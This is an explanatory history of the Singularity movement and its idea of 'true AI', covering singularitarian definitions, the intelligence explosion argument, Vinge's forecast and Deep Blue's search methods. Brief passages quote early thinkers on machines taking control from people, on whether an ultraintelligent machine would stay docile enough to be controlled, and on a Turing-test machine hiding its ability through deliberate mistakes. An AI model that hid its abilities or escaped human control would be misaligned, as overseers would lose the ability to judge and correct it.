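# The Singularity movement's goal of true artificial intelligence and how its proponents defined it

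## The Singularity movement, its goal and its vocabulary

The Singularity movement was a small, loose group of programmers, writers and futurists who called themselves singularitarians. In the late 1990s they set out to bring about the singularity, the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. Most of them hoped to do this by building a machine with general intelligence, able to learn and work across many subjects as a person can. They called such a machine true AI or real AI to distinguish it from the AI programs of the time, which each did a single task such as playing chess.

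Five people did much to define the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher, wrote the movement's founding documents at about twenty and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He later became one of the best-known opponents of building superhuman AI any time soon. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his reading machines for the blind, brought the idea to a mass audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, ran an AI company in New York in the late 1990s and later organised conferences and edited books on general-purpose AI. Peter Voss, an engineer and software entrepreneur, started a company to build a machine that could learn anything. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for Goertzel, co-wrote a mathematical definition of machine intelligence and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, which is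 now Google's AI laboratory.

### From believer to activist

The word "singularitarian" is older than the movement. Mark Plus coined it in 1991 among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology) who liked inventing words. The *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of the Extropians' glossary, gives Plus's meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled the old definition slightly differently, as a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Both definitions describe an opinion and don't require any particular action.

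Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who would act. He recalled asking Plus for "ownership of the word" when he decided to build a movement, and Plus agreed. Editors at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have preserved this remark. He started with a mailing list, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, told the Extropians that its members were interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible". He reported that people had repeatedly complained that the Extropians' own list had too little talk about what to do now and too few people with the resources to do it. So he banned debate on whether a given future was desirable in principle, along with most philosophy and ethics, and vetted every applicant. Singularitarians seemed to him to have too much brainpower relative to their money, and he expected to relax the standard of dedication for "any random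 millionaire" who might be interested.

*The Singularitarian Principles* established that a singularitarian was now someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works towards it. Yudkowsky attributed the change to reading "-arian" as an active advocate instead of a believer, and "Singularity" as the event itself instead of the idea.

The activist sense never fully replaced the looser ones. In "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", a chapter of his 2005 book, Kurzweil defined a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life, which is close to the 1991 sense. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". According to *The Singularity Wars*, Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded,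 eventually bought the "Singularity" brand from Yudkowsky's institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The four definitional principles

Yudkowsky listed nine principles in the extended edition, which he revised in April 2001. In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle an absolute test that would apply even to a singularitarian AI, but most needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. He marked the remaining four, Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism, as definitional. He wrote that the other five describe typical singularitarians without defining them.

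The first term, Singularity, differs from the others because it excludes almost nobody. It concerns what a person expects the event to be, and Yudkowsky accepted a very wide range of answers. One singularitarian might expect enormously faster economic growth that ends poverty and hunger. Another might expect the mass of the planet to become tiny computers, with every human living in a private paradise inside them. He argued that both should work on about the same things today, so the difference should matter little. In practice, he thought it mattered a good deal, because people who spend years imagining a mind far more rational than their own start to remodel themselves on it.

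Activism is central to the redefinition. Yudkowsky treated it as a matter of degree and put rough numbers on it. Helping when an opportunity happens to turn up counts for 25%, looking for opportunities counts for 50%, and full-scale planning to create them counts for 80%. He conceded that for many people activism might at that time consist of waiting for something to do, but he still required the will to act.

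Yudkowsky's principle of Ultratechnology is that the singularity is a natural event with a technological trigger. "If you do something by pressing a button, it's technology", he wrote, and if you do it by chanting a spell, it is magic. A person with religious reasons for wanting the singularity could still be a singularitarian, provided they kept religion out of the engineering. Under the same principle, he insisted that greater-than-human intelligence must involve better hardware, so a new philosophy of life that made its followers wiser would not qualify. He said that AI, direct modification of brains, and brain-computer interfaces would qualify.

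The principle of globalism excludes people who want a singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky gave the example of a woman who believes that the first person to upload her mind into a computer will win everything and leave everyone else out, and who wants to be that person. She is trying to cause a singularity, but he would not call her a singularitarian, just as he would not call someone who wants liberty only for himself a libertarian. The principle does not require altruism or even optimism. A singularitarian could believe that the singularity would exterminate humanity, so long as she expected to die with everyone else. She could also believe that the first group to build AI would control the universe, so long as she was willing to let another singularitarian build it.

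It is doubtful that the principles had much force. Yudkowsky claimed no special authority over them, and he held to that when people teased him about it. In September 2000, a member of the Extropians' list proposed the name "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* that "This is not a cult" and that he had no authority over any other singularitarian. The word "singularitarian" had clearly caught on a year later, when the philosopher Max More (2001), who led the Extropians' institute, listed it among the obvious terms he still had to add to their glossary.

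None of the four principles requires artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's preference for it came from a fear of nanotechnology, the building of machines out of individual molecules, which he expected to lead inevitably to a very short global war. He argued that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that people could choose only which came first, and that an intelligence could at least have a conscience. He thought banning nanotechnology would only hand it to rogue states and terrorists, so the remaining option was to finish AI sooner. The argument depends heavily on its premise about nanotechnology and on the hope that a very intelligent machine would also be decent. Yudkowsky already had doubts about that hope by the 2001 revision, and he later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

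### Three meanings of "singularity"

Because the first principle was loose, people who agreed that they were waiting for the singularity later found that they expected different things. Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), and gave a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim for each.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological advances help produce further advances, so change speeds up, while people still expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong version, this acceleration follows smooth, usually exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

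The "event horizon" meaning of the Singularity, which Yudkowsky attributed to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, centers on the emergence of something smarter than a human. On this view, all progress so far has come from human brains, so once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. Predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would require playing chess at its level, and predicting anything a superhuman mind might do would likewise require matching its intelligence.

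The intelligence explosion, an idea of the statistician I. J. Good, adds a feedback loop. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can raise intelligence, then smarter minds will make still smarter ones. In the strong version, this runs away like a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one improvement leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10 and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and growth continues until physical limits stop it. Yudkowsky offered no measurement of *k* in the post. The core claim doesn't need one, because feedback with *k* below 1 still makes minds smarter than they would otherwise have been.

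The schools differ in whether they require a machine with general intelligence. Accelerating change does not. Kurzweil expected AI to be one of the thresholds the curves would cross, but they could in principle steepen through biotechnology or anything else. The event horizon requires a mind above the human level, but this could be a person with a computer wired into her brain, and Yudkowsky listed brain-computer interfaces beside AI. His first illustration of the intelligence explosion also involved humans with such interfaces, who would probably use their extra intelligence to design better ones. Only the strong form of the explosion strongly favours machines, because its progress runs at the speed of transistors and a mind that still depends on living neurons cannot keep up. Even then, a human mind copied into a computer might be enough. A person could therefore be a singularitarian with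 no interest in AI, and the movement concentrated on AI because it judged that route to be the fastest.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people mixed the schools together. The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, predicting what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the strong event horizon, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion, under which progress would outpace the trend. People had long mixed the schools. The glossary that More reissued in 2001 combines the first school with the second by defining the singularity as a time when development "accelerates enormously", so that nothing beyond it "can reliably be conceived". It lists AI as one driver among several, beside nanotechnology, neuroscience and perhaps uploading.

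### True AI, narrow AI and general intelligence

"True AI" was never a technical term, and Yudkowsky used it in passing. In the glossary to *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long study of how to make an AI benevolent, Yudkowsky used it after criticizing older programs. Programmers would enter the statements that a hamburger is food and that a human can eat food, and the program would deduce that a human can eat a hamburger. This was supposed to be knowledge about hamburgers, but if the English words are replaced with arbitrary labels, the program has only "a G0122 can H8911 a G8733". Yudkowsky credited the point to the AI researcher Drew McDermott. A true AI, by contrast, would probably read one programming language as easily as another, because parsing code is trivial compared with understanding what the code is for.

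Narrow AI is the contrasting term for a system that does well in one specialised area but cannot apply that ability elsewhere. A satellite-navigation program finds the quickest way across a city better than most taxi drivers, but it cannot plan a dinner. Goertzel, Legg, Voss and others later used the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system that can solve many kinds of problems in many domains and learn new ones. An example would be a program that learned bookkeeping one month and organic chemistry the next without a programmer rebuilding it. Definitions of AGI differ on how many domains a system must cover and how well it must do in them.

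An AI's breadth and its level of ability are separate matters, and confusing them causes many of the arguments about AGI. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but narrow. Yudkowsky's glossary calls the reverse case "infrahuman AI", which usually means a fairly mature system that is capable of general thought but still well short of a human. He called the definition of "human-equivalence", the threshold at which an AI can do work as good as a person's, "ambiguous and arguable". Superintelligence is at the high end of both scales, meaning an intellect far above the best human minds in practically every field, from physics to diplomacy.

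### The two senses of "strong AI"

"Strong AI" has two largely unrelated meanings. Kurzweil uses it for machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence, a definition based on what the machine can do. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has a mind. He meant to refute that thesis with an argument known as the Chinese room.

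The Extropians' *Lexicon of Terms* mixes two senses of "strong AI". One entry uses Kurzweil's sense, defining the "strong AI problem" as the making of a human-level intelligence. Another describes Searle as attacking the "strong AI postulate", which the *Lexicon* defines as the assumption that somebody could, at least in principle, build an intelligent machine. Searle did not dispute this, since he thought that brains were machines and that they could think. He rejected the narrower claim that the mind is a program, which the *Lexicon* mentions only as a variant.

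Suppose a program can do the whole job of a good solicitor, including interviewing clients, drafting contracts, finding weak clauses in the other side's draft and learning new areas of law when necessary. If it does every other kind of mental work equally well, it is strong AI in Kurzweil's sense, regardless of what happens inside it. Searle could still maintain that it manipulates symbols without understanding them, and its performance would not prove him wrong. Now suppose a program really does understand the world, but only as well as a two-year-old does. It would fail Kurzweil's standard because it could not do any work an employer would pay for. It would still make the thesis Searle called strong AI true, because a computer would have a mind by virtue of its program.

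## From thinking machines to smarter-than-human machines, 1950 to 1993

The goal of building a machine with general intelligence predates the singularitarians. The founders of AI research shared it in the 1950s, though they wrote mostly about matching human abilities. Good argued in 1965 that such a machine would far surpass people, and in 1993 Vinge predicted when this would happen.

### Turing's imitation game

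Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, wanted to know whether machines could think, but he distrusted the question. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) remarked that anyone who tried to answer it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would end up running an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a question about a parlour game.

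In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing put a digital computer in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man. People now call this version the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

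Turing liked the format because an interrogator can bring in almost any subject. In his sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, an addition and a chess move. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing did not comment on the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. The test therefore can't measure ability above the human level, and a machine with such ability must hide it to pass. Turing also conceded that a machine might do badly because it thinks in a way quite unlike a person's. Since failure proves little, he based his argument on what people would say about a machine that succeeded.

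In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast about the year 2000, but organisers of later contests have sometimes treated it as a pass mark.

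Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, nobody could know that another person thinks either. Examiners already used oral questioning to find out whether a student understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion", and Turing thought a machine that could defend its sonnet line by line should be judged the same way. Searle later reopened this dispute with his Chinese room argument.

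Another objection is closer to the distinction between narrow and general AI. Each machine people knew did one limited job and was useless for a slightly different one, so they concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing attributed this limitation to the small storage of the machines they had seen. He also pointed out that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. This does not yet make it a general intelligence, because someone has to program it afresh for each machine it imitates.

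Writing the whole program by hand looked impractical. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at his rate for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He proposed instead to write a program like a child's mind and educate it. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. This would resemble evolution, except that an intelligent person would choose the changes. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to make some behaviour more likely and some less, but would also need a language for giving orders, because rewards and punishments carry so little information. Turing had tried this on one child machine and admitted that the experiment was not really a success.

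In 1950, Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He could not decide whether to start with something abstract such as chess or to give a machine good sense organs and teach it English. He expected programs to help write their own programs in the near future. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes him in 1951 as thinking it probable that machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. The idea that machines would surpass people was therefore present almost from the beginning, although the Turing test does not measure whether they have.

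### The Dartmouth conjecture and the General Problem Solver

AI got its name from a 1955 funding proposal, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for ten men to work for two months at Dartmouth College in 1956. They based the project on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans", and improve themselves. They thought existing computers might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but that the shortage of good programs was a bigger obstacle.

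McCarthy and colleagues also wrote that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably do things best described as self-improvement. They gave the subject three sentences and drew no conclusion about where self-improvement might lead. The conjecture deals with features of intelligence one at a time, so a researcher could accept it and spend a career on one feature without asking how the features would combine into a machine that could do everything.

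Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had brought a working theorem-proving program to the Dartmouth meeting, predicted in 1958 that in the "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to. They also expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years.

Newell and Simon (1958) described their own attempt at breadth, the General Problem Solver (GPS), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* at the end of that year. GPS works by means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces it. If it cannot apply the operation yet, it sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can, and treats that subgoal the same way.

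An instructional-design reference page, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, traces how GPS solves a small logic puzzle by turning the formula "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". In ordinary words, GPS starts with "It is raining, and if Paul is not at home then Quentin is" and ends with "Quentin or Paul is at home, and it is raining".

1. The two halves are in the wrong order. GPS has a rule for swapping them, and the result is "(if not P then Q) and R".
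2. The right-hand halves now match, but the left-hand half has an "if … then" where the target has an "or". Removing this difference becomes a subgoal.
3. GPS tries a rule that works only on formulas of another shape. Getting the left half into that shape would be no easier than the subgoal it already has, so it abandons the attempt.
4. It tries another rule, which turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. One more swap makes the two formulas identical, and the run ends.

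Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic. Given different objects and operations, the same program could work on a different kind of puzzle, which is why Newell and Simon called it general. But a person had to supply the objects, the operations, the list of differences that mattered, and which operations reduced which differences. In the puzzle above, much of the cleverness lies in knowing to look at the order of the halves and the word joining them, and a person had worked that out before GPS started.

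Later AGI researchers denied that GPS was general, because it did not learn. Solving a hundred logic puzzles left it no better prepared for the next one, and it could not take up a new subject until people had described it for the program. Its generality was therefore rather like that of Turing's universal computer, which will do anything that somebody writes a program for. Newell and Simon were aware of the gap and took up learning within a year, in *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959). According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (1997), Newell increasingly concentrated on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept GPS and its sister programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. He was still working on the problem in the last decade of his life, with a system called Soar.

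### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good had worked with Turing, and he skipped the question of matching people. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He had sketched the consequence as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser, and in 1965 he gave it the name "intelligence explosion". The argument takes him only a few lines, and it is easier to examine with its steps apart:

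1. An ultraintelligent machine is much better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same in its turn, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

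Good left step 4 unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied it when Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument in a stricter form.

Hardly anybody would dispute the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Steps 3 and 4 then follow almost from the definition, because Good's machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, including design. The argument depends most on step 5, which requires both that the machine's successor be a better designer than the machine and that it be better by a large enough margin. The definition guarantees neither, because it compares the machine only with people.

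Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and wrote that human survival depended on building one early. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but did not guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them. He called the first one the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before this condition. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, included the condition but thought it too hopeful, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

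### How much better is the next machine?

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His version of the argument has a premise for each level: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++.

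The middle premise concerns the step from matching human intelligence to surpassing it, which Good's definition leaves out. Chalmers argues that the premise holds if people make the first AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning seem extendible. Ordinary reproduction is not, because improving the process of conception does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same brain. People could therefore reach human-level AI by a method that cannot be extended, although Chalmers expects that such an AI would help them find one that can.

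Chalmers's last premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1ⁿ after *n* generations, which passes 100 at the forty-ninth generation. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, the gain is 10 per cent at first, then 5, then 2.5, halving every time. Every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Good's statement that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" is true in both cases, but only the first is an intelligence explosion.

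Chalmers supports the thesis with a historical comparison. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human is small, yet it enabled Turing to design a computer when an average human could design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers this very weak evidence because it samples one moment, at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that the comparison shifts from intelligence to design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

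Thorstad himself argues that improvements get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and companies kept up the pace only by adding more people and money. A single bottleneck can also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Nor does intelligence grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts anyone would want to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

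Thorstad is right that the Turing example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations of machines. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system and for enough generations to reach AI++, so evidence that returns eventually fall does not refute him. In the example above, reaching AI++ takes forty-nine generations if a hundredfold increase is enough. The two disagree about whether returns fall off before that point, and neither has a measurement that would settle it. A period in which AI speeds up AI research would not settle it either, since Thorstad grants that research in its early stages often has constant or rising returns.

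Chalmers also asks whether the argument needs general intelligence. It works for any ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, and programming might be one. An explosion in programming ability would matter more widely only if other abilities, such as doing science, rose along with it. Many mental abilities go together in people, but Chalmers leaves open how far they would in machines.

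### Vinge's four routes

Good wrote about an explosion of intelligence but did not call it a "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, in a conversation his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge the essential thing was intelligence above the human level, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches".

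He presented his paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993, and he listed four ways in which technology might produce such an intelligence:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
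- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense, and Vinge did not think it the easiest. He suspected that building up from the human mind, which he called intelligence amplification, would be much easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He recommended letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity first.

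Vinge never defines "awake". He comes closest when he calls the same machines "self-aware" later in the paper, and he imagines surprised researchers protesting that all their previous models were "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. But he also uses waking up for the moment when the intellectual runaway begins. Awareness and ability are separate here, as they are in the two senses of "strong AI", and a machine could have one without the other. Because he does not distinguish them, Vinge counts Searle's Chinese room among the reasons why the singularity might never happen. Chalmers avoids this problem by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, so a machine can be superintelligent for the purposes of his argument whether or not it has an inner life.

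Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. A friend had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which he admitted was weak support. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might compute far more than people believed, in which case existing computers could be ten billion times too weak. Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had gone well past the brain's power. If the minority was right about neurons, he thought, the singularity might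 never happen. Hardware improvement would slow in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the complex design work it required. The world would have very powerful computers that never became self-aware, and progress would end.

Most of the founders had aimed only for human equivalence, which Vinge expected to be a brief stage. He observed that the controversy about AI had so far been over whether anyone could build a machine equal to a human. If someone could, he had little doubt that more intelligent machines would follow shortly. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster would be only "weakly superhuman", and he thought most speculation about superintelligence stopped there. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind, and he admitted he could not describe it. To illustrate the difference, he imagined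 a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

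## Why a chess champion did not count as true AI

In May 1997, four years after Vinge presented his forecast, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. People who wanted to build true AI did not think this brought them much closer to it. They came to use chess programs as their standard example of narrow AI, and their definitions of general intelligence mostly start from what such programs lack. Many founders of AI research would have expected a chess champion to be a much bigger advance.

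### What people expected a chess champion to be

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. They were reasoning from human players, who have to plan, judge, remember and learn from mistakes to play well, so it was natural to think that a strong machine would have to do the same.

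Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a similar hope. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a history of the Deep Blue match, quotes him in 1949 as calling computer chess a problem of no practical importance that might act "as a wedge in attacking other problems of greater significance". *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) quotes the reasons he gave a year later for choosing chess. The rules define exactly which moves are allowed and what counts as winning, the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and a human opponent provides a clear measure of the machine's ability. Critics later used the precision of the rules, which Shannon liked, as an argument against Deep Blue.

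In 1989, after winning two games against one of Deep Blue's predecessors, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He said this was impossible. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar inference in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

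All of them assumed that only a general mind could play chess at the highest level. That was reasonable while people were the only strong players, but Deep Blue's play disproved it, because the machine played in a way no person could.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) describes three jobs a chess program has to do: generate the legal moves, search through sequences of them, and evaluate the positions at the end. The sequences form a game tree, in which the current position is the root, every legal move is a branch, and every reply is a further branch. Programmers count the tree's depth in half-moves, so one move by White and one by Black make a depth of two.

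Suppose White can move a knight, a bishop or the queen, Black has three replies to each move, and the program searches no further. It scores the nine resulting positions in pawns from White's side, so +1 means White is a pawn ahead.

| White's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| Bishop | −2 | +9 | +2 | −2 |
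| Queen | 0 | +5 | −6 | −6 |

Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White, so each move is worth only the lowest score in its row. White then moves the knight, because its row has the highest value. The bishop move could win a queen (+9) only if Black blundered. This procedure is called minimax, and in a deeper tree the program applies it backwards from the end positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

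The program can choose the same move after scoring only five of the nine positions. The scores in the knight's row show that White can get at least +1. The first reply to the bishop move gives −2, so the bishop move cannot be worth more than −2, and the program can drop it without scoring the other two replies. It drops the queen move after one reply for the same reason. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search.

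The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it had started with the queen and finished with the knight, it would have had to score all nine positions, because it would not have found a good move early enough to rule anything out. Programs therefore try the most promising moves first, often beginning with captures of the most valuable pieces.

Marsland puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35. A full search to a depth of six half-moves ends in 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. If the program always tried the best move first, then with *W* moves per position and a depth of *D*, pruning would leave

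*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1

end positions, where the brackets mean rounding half of *D* up and down. For the small tree above this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess at a depth of six it is 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749, which is less than a twenty-thousandth of the full number. Real programs do worse than this, since a program that always knew the best move would have no need to search.

Deep Blue combined pruning with speed. According to its design slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, it ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 16 special chess chips per node and examined 200 million positions per second on average. In three minutes, roughly the time a tournament player has for each move, it could examine 36 billion positions. That would be enough to search six half-moves and part of a seventh exhaustively, or twelve with ideal pruning. Hsu and colleagues, some of whom went on to build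 Deep Blue, reported that each additional half-move had added about 200 points to a program's chess rating. If that rate held for six more half-moves, they would add 1,200 points, about the difference between an average tournament player and a strong grandmaster.

Most of the chess knowledge was in the evaluation function, the formula that scores the end positions. The simplest version only counts the pieces on each side. Better versions also add points for features such as a safe king, control of the centre and well-placed pawns, and somebody has to decide how much each is worth. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had about 120 adjustable parameters. Its designers set many of them by collecting 900 games between masters and looking for the weights that best reproduced the masters' choices. The design slides for Deep Blue set the goal of putting every evaluation term from the chess books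 onto the chip, with extra terms for every known weakness of computer players. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin advised the team.

No matter how fast a chess machine is, it has to stop searching somewhere, which can cause strange mistakes. In a position that Marsland gives, Black is bound to lose the queen to a bishop but can delay this by putting pawns in the bishop's way one after another. Each pawn delays the loss by two half-moves. After eight half-moves the queen is still on the board, so a simple program that stops there calculates that giving up four pawns has saved the queen, when in fact it will lose all five pieces. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and they reduced it by continuing the search through any series of captures until the position was quiet. Hsu and colleagues also made the program search further ahead wherever a player had only one good reply.

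Strong human players choose moves quite differently. In a 1938 study described by Hoekenga, the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud. The grandmasters considered no more moves than the players just below them, but they went straight to better ones. *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer's 2001 survey of game-playing programs, puts the champion's rate at two positions a second and the machine's at 200 million. Hsu and colleagues acknowledged the contrast, writing that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing".

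### What Kasparov thought he saw

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match and Deep Blue won the second. The next three were draws, and Kasparov resigned the last after 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½ to 2½.

The second game shook Kasparov. He offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, but Deep Blue did not take it and continued its attack, which looked eerily human to him and many spectators. He resigned, and learnt the next day that he could have forced a draw. He came to suspect that a person had helped the machine and demanded printouts of its calculations, which IBM gave him only after the match.

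An odd move in the first game had also puzzled Kasparov. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a magazine history of AI, Deep Blue engineer Murray Campbell revealed long afterwards that the move was a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random. Kasparov, one of the best judges of chess in the world, had taken this random move for a sign of either human interference or humanlike thought. The moves in a single game, whether good or odd, turned out to be poor evidence of what sort of system was producing them.

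### The case that Deep Blue was narrow

Drew McDermott, the AI researcher whose criticism of older programs Yudkowsky later borrowed, told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He admitted the mistake in a *New York Times* article within days of the match. In the longer version, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) called the machine unintelligent "because it is so narrow". It could win at chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. A writer in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, made the same complaint by imagining a person who could beat a grandmaster but couldn't pass the salt.

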